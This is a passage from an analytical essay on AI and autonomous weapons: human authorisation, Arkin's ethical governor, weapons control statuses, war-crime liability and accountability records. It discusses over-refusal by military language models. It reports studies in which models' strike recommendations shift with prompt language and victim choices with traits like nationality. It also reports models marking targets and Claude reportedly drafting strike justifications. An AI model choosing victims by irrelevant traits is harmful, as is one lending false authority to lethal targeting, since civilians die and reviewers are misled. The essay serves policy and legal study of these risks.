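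Changing something irrelevant, such as the language of the prompt, gives better evidence of whether a system understands that it is killing. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) put three scenarios to nine models in four languages, 30 times each, for a total of 3,240 runs. Its full title implies that models are less likely to recommend a strike when asked in Japanese. A separate test with Claude Sonnet varied the language of the prompt and the language of the reasoning independently, to see which made the difference. If language changes whether a model recommends killing many people, the recommendation can't rest entirely on the value of their lives.

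*KillBench* (2026), by the AI company White Circle, tested whether personal traits affect a model's choice of victim. In 20 scenarios, some of them military, a model had to choose a victim from four people who were identical except for one trait. The study ran more than 1.35 million trials on 15 models. By the company's estimate, Qwen3 235B was ten times more likely to kill a person with a particular set of traits, which included being Russian, obese and without a phone. That figure combines separately measured effects, so it is a rough estimate despite the large number of trials. Forcing a choice may also exaggerate a preference that would rarely affect the outcome if the model could decline to choose, though owning a phone shouldn't affect who dies in either case.

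Conduct can also change when a developer releases a new model, so certifying one version's judgement would give a commander little evidence about the next version's. According to NDTV, Claude Opus 4.5 marked at least one target in 6% of satellite responses, and Opus 5.5, released less than a year later, did so in 92%. Over the same period, xAI's Grok fell from 44% to 13%. The Vals researchers link Anthropic's change to a document on Claude's conduct that the company rewrote in January 2026, though the timing alone doesn't prove the link.

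### A licence, a refusal or a warning

Understanding is a poor basis for allowing a system to kill without human authorisation. Arguments from dignity mostly depend on understanding in the sense of consciousness or an appreciation of life's value, and nobody can test for either. Testers can measure whether a system predicts deaths and applies the law, but current models do neither reliably enough. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues for assessing whether military AI is fit for purpose under the conditions in which people use it. Passing such tests would justify some trust in a model under those conditions, but would not answer the objection that a machine cannot hold a permission to kill. A machine that could hold one might also have a claim not to be sent to fight.

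Understanding is more useful as a reason to refuse. A model that recognises a stretcher or a child should not help to attack them, and few people would object to that. Many other refusals are less welcome to armies. FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026), who work on language models for military use, treat unnecessary refusals as a defect because soldiers need accurate answers quickly in dangerous situations. They tested 31 public models and three military ones with questions written by veterans of the US Army and special forces. They are right that a medic who asks about blast wounds shouldn't receive a lecture. The remedy is to keep the model's ability to refuse and improve its understanding, so that it can better tell such questions from unlawful ones.

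A system's refusal to kill can't be the main protection. It fails when the user hides the purpose from the system, and it may come only after the first deaths. A mistaken refusal can also cause deaths, for instance if an air-defence system didn't fire at a missile because it misidentified the missile as an airliner.

Understanding could still serve as a safeguard under human authorisation. A model could warn the lieutenant reviewing a target that the building looks like a school, or pause an attack until she has looked again, but it could never approve an attack. Sparrow objects to designs in which a weapon refers a case to a person only when it is uncertain, because recognising that a case is ethically difficult takes as much judgement as deciding it. His objection is strong if an attack goes ahead whenever the model raises no warning, but much weaker if a person has to authorise every attack,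 since she would still examine the cases that the model failed to flag.

However, the reviewer might examine targets less carefully when the software raises no warning. At Minab, some staff reportedly expected the Maven targeting software to flag outdated intelligence. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) makes a related argument that some systems built on language models are unsuitable for targeting because the initiative and interpretation that make them attractive can leave human judgement with little effect. Recording the reviewer's own view first would help here too, and the software should never display the absence of a warning as a sign that the target is lawful.

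## How do the tests combine in particular cases, and who answers for a mistake?

Combining the tests makes a system more cautious, but it doesn't make any single test more accurate. The most important tests also differ between cases, for example between a missile attack on a ship and a bank siege. When an approved attack kills the wrong people, the state may owe compensation, but a court often cannot convict anyone of a war crime, because those involved believed the target was lawful.

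### The ethical governor

Around 2009 Ronald Arkin and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology built a prototype "ethical governor" with money from the US Army. They named it after the governor on a steam engine, which keeps the engine within safe limits. The program sits between the part of a robot that proposes an attack and the part that fires, and works through five steps:

1. It checks that a human has authorised lethal force and accepted responsibility for it, and that military necessity exists.
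2. It checks that the sensors have identified the target with more certainty than a threshold set before the mission.
3. It compares the attack with every prohibition, such as the ban on attacking hospitals. If even one applies, the robot holds its fire.
4. It looks for an order that requires the attack, such as an order to engage enemy convoys. One order is enough, but without any the robot does not fire.
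5. It searches for the weapon and release point that would destroy the target with the least harm to civilians. If that harm is still too great for the target's importance, it blocks the attack.

If a target has surrendered or is wounded, the robot stops treating him as a combatant and tells friendly forces to take him prisoner.

The fourth step holds the robot to a stricter rule than a soldier, who may attack any lawful target. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) requires an attack to be obligatory, not merely permissible. This partly answers Shany and Shereshevsky's worry that autonomous weapons would use all the force the law allows. But the restraint depends on narrow orders, and an order to attack every enemy soldier would remove it.

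The researchers tested the governor on a simulated drone that could attack in two zones. In the first zone, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In the second, the drone found a convoy near a hospital, a block of flats and a parked taxi. The governor rejected a release point from which the bomb would have damaged the hospital. It then found one that spared both buildings, though anyone in the taxi might have died.

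The simulation shows that a program can apply rules to facts it already has, but not that a weapon can establish those facts. The researchers acknowledged that accurate identification was a major assumption. The US target record for the school at Minab still described a military compound, so if the governor had received that record, its ban on attacking schools would not have stopped the strike. The researchers also invented the figures for acceptable harm. Their table allowed "low" collateral damage for a target at the second of five levels of importance and "high" damage at the fifth, but commanders would still have to decide how many deaths each word allows.

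Arkin told the science writer Paul Hyman that the Pentagon gave him little or no feedback after he handed in such projects, and that he did not know whether it would use the design.

### Hold, tight and free

Armies already have a simpler way to set limits in advance. The U.S. Army's air and missile defence manual, *FM 3-01* (2020), describes three weapons control statuses that a commander can declare for an area and a period. Under "weapons hold", a unit may fire only in self-defence or on orders from a higher authority. Under "weapons tight", the normal status, it may fire only at targets it has identified as hostile. Under "weapons free", it may fire at anything it has not positively identified as friendly.

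Weapons tight and weapons free differ in how they treat unidentified objects. Suppose a radar is tracking 20 aircraft, and the crew has identified six as hostile and nine as friendly, but cannot identify the other five. The crew may fire at only the six hostile aircraft under weapons tight, but may also fire at the five unidentified ones under weapons free.

Will Thibeau of the Claremont Institute, a conservative think tank, argues in The Blaze (2026) that the same statuses should govern autonomous weapons, with doctrine reserving the loosest ones for places where targets are easy to tell apart. He would allow tight or free in a declared conflict zone in the Taiwan Strait with little civilian traffic and easily recognised warships. In central Tehran he would require hold, so that a human authorised each attack.

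This is a sensible way to match approval to the setting, and commanders already know the vocabulary. But weapons free suits attacks on people poorly, because it treats anyone unidentified as a target, while humanitarian law presumes that a person is a civilian in case of doubt. Weapons hold is also looser than Thibeau suggests, since it lets a unit fire in self-defence without asking anyone. A patrol robot on hold could therefore shoot a man it wrongly classified as an attacker. Because a robot has no life to lose, an army that adopted Thibeau's scheme should not let machines on hold fire in self-defence.

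No weapons control status can correct a wrong identification. The Patriot battery that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 could have fired even under "weapons tight", which permits fire only at targets identified as hostile, because its computer had classified the jet as a hostile missile.

### Three tests that are each wrong 5% of the time

Suppose a weapon must pass three independent tests before it fires, and each test wrongly blocks 5% of lawful attacks. About 86% of lawful attacks would pass all three (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95), so together the tests would wrongly block about 14%.

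Suppose 100 proposed attacks should each fail only the discrimination test. In each, the threat is imminent and nothing less than killing would stop it, but the weapon has picked out the wrong person. If the discrimination test wrongly passes 5% of such cases, five get through it. The other two tests would stop about one in ten of these attacks, and only by mistake, because the attacks satisfy them. Extra tests help much more against attacks that should fail several of them. If attacks should fail two tests, and each test wrongly passes 5% of such cases, only one in 400 gets past both.

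Designers could make each test stricter. If that cut wrong passes from 5% to 1% but raised wrong blocks from 5% to 15%, the three tests together would block 39% of lawful attacks. That might be acceptable for a drone looking for soldiers, but not for a gun that has to stop a missile.

A human reviewer can help where another automatic test would not, because she can question any of the three answers. If she catches 80% of the errors that reach her, one of the five wrongful attacks goes ahead, but four go ahead if she is rushed and catches 20%.

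Commanders will look for a way round the tests when the tests block attacks they want. Arkin and colleagues would let a human, but never the robot, override the laws of war in an "imminent catastrophe", an exception they take from the philosopher Michael Walzer. The robot would first warn the commander of the consequences, and the commander would have to accept responsibility. The HALO Act, a U.S. Senate bill, contains something similar, perhaps by accident. It would require a commander's "independent review and analysis" before a weapon takes "actions contravening applicable law". Read literally, the clause requires a review of unlawful attacks when it ought to forbid them.

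### Five cases

The table assumes that the first two cases and the last take place during an armed conflict.

| Case | Human authorisation | Imminence | Necessity | Discrimination | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile approaching a ship | Captain approves the class in advance; crew can stop the gun | Met, if it is a missile | Met, unless jamming or a decoy would work | Strong on empty ocean, weak near air routes | Adds little, as a missile has nobody aboard |
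| Armoured column in open country | Commander chooses the formation | Not required | No general duty to capture the crews | Strong for tanks, weak for crews who surrender | Not required, but could help to spot surrender |
| Armed man in a city street | A person approves this attack | Required in policing, not for combatants in war | Strict in policing, disputed in war | Weak, because a rifle proves little | Could prompt a warning, never an approval |
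| Hostage-taker facing a police robot | An officer controls the release of force | Required, and can change in a second | Required: nothing less would protect life | Hard if hostages are close to him | Cannot replace the officer's judgement |
| Target list produced by software | A person approves each entry on separate evidence | Not required for lawful military targets | Buildings must offer a definite military advantage | No better than the data | Could flag a school, but silence proves nothing |

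Discrimination is the hardest test for the ship, because the crew may have only seconds. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, blames the *Vincennes* shootdown, which killed 290 civilians, on overload. Its *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) says the ship's commanders were dealing with aircraft and gunboats at once, near a commercial air route. CNAS thinks better software for combining the data might have prevented the shootdown.

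The philosopher Miller (2025) thinks that, against a large wave of attackers, it can be enough that a human is able to stop the defence before it starts or while it runs, without judging each shot. He finds the case harder when a single attacker arrives with civilians nearby, because a human ought to judge whether to fire but has no time to do so. He thinks automatic fire might be justified if the attacker would otherwise kill civilians on a massive scale, but he treats this as a dilemma whose answer may vary with the setting.

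For the armoured column, much depends on how large an area the weapon searches. The CBU-105, a US bomb used in Iraq in 2003, releases 40 small warheads over a group of vehicles that a human has chosen. Each warhead finds a vehicle by itself, within an area of about 1,500 by 500 feet. LOCAAS, a small munition that the Pentagon tested but never fielded, could fly 70 miles and then search 62 square miles for missile launchers, more than 2,000 times the CBU-105's area. CNAS reports that Pentagon leaders thought the risk of hitting the wrong target was too high, and that a data link would have added cost and new vulnerabilities.

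Suppose a commander sends a drone after a column of twelve tanks and jamming cuts the link. Two of the tanks then turn into a village, and the crew of a third climb out with their hands up. The army manual covers lost communications only for crewed units. An air-defence unit that loses all contact with headquarters goes into "autonomous operations", in which its commander takes full responsibility and follows the last orders received. The drone has no such officer aboard, so losing the link should narrow its authority. It could reasonably finish attacking the tanks still in open country, within the time and area the commander set. It should not attack the two in the village or look for other targets, and it should break off if it detects signs of surrender. If it cannot detect such signs, the commander should let it operate without a link for only a few minutes, because the chance that somebody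 has surrendered grows with time.

An armed man in a street may be a lawful target under one body of law and not under another. A weapon can't work out from video whether an armed conflict exists or whether he belongs to a party to it, so a commander has to settle both questions before the mission. Someone then has to judge whether the man himself is a lawful target. Human approval doesn't guarantee that this judgement is correct. CNAS cites an analysis of operations in Afghanistan in which misidentified targets accounted for about half the civilian casualties US forces caused, and human operators made most of those mistakes. Whoever approves the strike needs more evidence than a glimpse of a rifle, such as a report from soldiers nearby or an hour of watching what he does.

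In the hostage case, if the robot fires too early or at the wrong person, someone dies who need not have. If it fires too late, the hostage may die. A police chief may not have time to approve the shot when it becomes necessary, so she might tell the officer at the controls in advance to fire only if the man points his gun at a hostage. This is like a captain's advance approval of Phalanx, but a threat to a hostage is much harder to recognise than a missile. A man who swings his arm while shouting at a negotiator may briefly point the gun at everyone in the room.

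Miller assumes, without argument, that autonomous weapons are unacceptable in peacetime policing. The hostage case supplies an argument, because the condition for firing depends on what the hostage-taker seems about to do, and a program that misreads him cannot be held to account afterwards. The police also need a weapon that suits the task, and the explosive that Dallas police used in 2016 would be useless with hostages in the room.

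A human may approve an entry on a target list without verifying it. After the school strike in Minab, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether AI had identified the school as a target and, if so, whether a human had verified it, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026). In October the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human made the final decision, EconoTimes reported. Even if he is right, that would not establish that anyone had checked what the building was.

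Military Times also reports that Maven uses Anthropic's Claude model to rank targets and draft a legal justification for each strike. If so, the same system may supply the target, its priority and the argument that attacking it is lawful. Reading a convincing draft would not give a reviewer any new information about the target. Hindustan Times reports that officials told Bloomberg the order for an overwhelming opening assault had shortened the time for finalising targets.

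### What counts as a war crime

Most war crimes require a guilty state of mind. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, makes it a crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilians. In 2003 the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in the Galić case that recklessness could be enough for a similar crime, but negligence could not. An officer who honestly believes that a school is a barracks does not intend to attack civilians, even if he should have checked. If he suspects it is a school and approves the strike anyway, he has a much weaker defence.

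Software raises a less familiar problem. Suppose a commander approves attacks on 100 people from a list that he knows is 90% accurate. He doesn't know which entries are wrong, but he can be nearly certain that some are. Under the Rome Statute, a person can count as intending a result if he is aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. A prosecutor could argue that the commander therefore intended to kill about ten people whom the law protects. The commander's lawyer would answer that he aimed each attack at someone he believed to be a fighter, and it is unclear who would win.

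The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe the Minab strike was a war crime, which is a lower standard of proof than a criminal conviction requires. A court would also have to establish what particular people knew. The United States has never joined the International Criminal Court.

Command responsibility makes a commander criminally liable for crimes by subordinates if he knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. It is hard to apply to machines because a subordinate must first have committed a crime. Miller argues that a machine cannot commit one, since it has no intentions, and that punishing it would be meaningless. If a lieutenant approved the target by honest mistake, there may again be no crime for her colonel to answer for. The colonel can still be criminally liable for his own acts, for example if he sends a weapon into a market knowing that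 it can't tell shoppers from soldiers.

Naming an accountable officer does not change this. Under the HALO Act, the designated commander would be accountable "under applicable military and international laws", so the bill would identify a person without creating a new offence. Thibeau argues that a commander who declares weapons free for a machine is responsible for what it does, just as he would be for a human crew. But human crews and their commanders often face few consequences; the Pentagon punished nobody for the 2021 drone strike on the aid worker's car in Kabul.

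A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, whether or not any individual is guilty. If it breaks humanitarian law, for instance by not taking feasible precautions, it owes reparation. State responsibility is therefore the best fit for mistakes that many people contributed to, but it is hard to enforce against a powerful state. After the *Vincennes* shootdown, Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice. In a 1996 settlement, the United States agreed to pay the families of the Iranian victims $61.8 million, without admitting legal liability. In the Minab case, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, the UN mission found reasonable grounds to hold the United States directly responsible, but the United States denies responsibility.

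### Is there a responsibility gap?

Some philosophers think that nobody can fairly be held responsible for some killings by autonomous weapons. Andreas Matthias argued that the operator of a learning machine cannot predict its behaviour, and that it is unjust to blame people for what they could not control. Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons. He argued that war is just only if someone can be held responsible for its crimes, and that blaming the commander for a fully autonomous weapon's decision would be unfair to both the commander and the victims.

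Arkin and colleagues reply that designers can assign responsibility before the mission. In their system, an operator must read every order that could require the robot to kill, see the justification for it and tick a box to accept it. The operator must also confirm that their training is up to date and consider experts' opinions on similar past missions. The people who wrote the rules of engagement and those who translated them into code are also responsible. To answer Matthias, Arkin and colleagues would prevent the robot from learning during a mission and require the operator to approve any change to its rules beforehand.

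Having operators tick a box to accept each order makes it much clearer who agreed to what, but it does not give them control. An operator who accepts 40 orders in two minutes because the aircraft is waiting is easier to blame but no better able to prevent a mistake.

Miller argues that responsibility is joint. He describes a soldier who reports a man digging, analysts who study the drone video and conclude that he is burying a bomb, a commander who orders the strike and an operator who fires. Each is responsible for their own part and, together with the others, for the death. The same applies when a machine does some of the work. If politicians, commanders or designers know, or should know, that a weapon is unpredictable and still put it into use, they are morally responsible for the harm that follows. He suggests that armed forces could make these duties part of people's jobs, and that courts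 might hold a whole unit criminally liable, with heavier punishment for commanders than for subordinates.

Miller seems right about most of the moral question. A drunk driver can't control his car when he hits someone, but he is to blame because he chose to drive. A commander who sends out a weapon he knows is unpredictable is in a similar position. If a commander took every reasonable precaution and the weapon failed in a way nobody could have foreseen, there may be nobody to blame, but that is also true when a tested bomb has a faulty fin.

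The gap in criminal law is harder to dismiss, and it exists even without autonomous weapons. At Minab, the staff who failed to update the database and the people who approved the target may each have been careless without committing a crime. Software can make such cases more common, because it gives each person a reason to think something else has done the checking. States could narrow the gap by making it an offence to use a weapon recklessly outside the conditions in which they have tested it. They could also agree to compensate civilians without requiring proof of fault.

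### What an investigator would need

| Question | Records |
|---|---|
| Who authorised force? | Name and time; whether the approval covered a target, a group or a class; what the reviewer's screen showed and for how long; refusals |
| Was the threat imminent? | Timed radar tracks or video from before the shot; warnings; any estimate of time to impact |
| Was killing necessary? | Alternatives considered and why each would fail; equipment on hand; who would have been in danger during a delay |
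| Was it the right target? | Date and source of each piece of evidence; software version and score; tested conditions; contrary evidence in other databases |
| What did the system understand? | What users told the model about its purpose; its full output; its warnings and who saw them |

The records should show what was on the reviewer's screen, because an investigator will otherwise know only what the database contained. If a recent photograph was in the system but two menus away, the designer may be more at fault than the reviewer. The records should also mark which words a person wrote and which the software drafted. A criminal court has to establish what the commander believed, and a legal justification written by Claude is evidence only of what the software produced.

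Investigators also need records of attacks that did not happen. Without these records, nobody can tell how often a test wrongly blocks a lawful attack, or whether a reviewer ever refuses one of any kind. In Arkin's design, military lawyers would review refused attacks. He told Hyman that this would "hopefully" discourage soldiers from attempting illegal ones.

The HALO Act and some of the other bills would require many of these records, but a drone that explodes on its target destroys any records on board, and it cannot send a copy first if jamming has cut its link. The army should therefore store a copy of the exact software, target profile, certainty threshold, area and time limit on the ground before launch. Investigators could then run the same software on images of the scene to see what it selects, although they could not recreate exactly what the drone's camera recorded.

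Someone outside the chain of command must also be able to read the records. Hindustan Times, citing Bloomberg, reports that some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States had hit the school at Minab. Almost eight months later, the Pentagon had not published its findings. A statute could set a deadline for giving the records to an independent investigator with a security clearance, even if the public saw only a summary.
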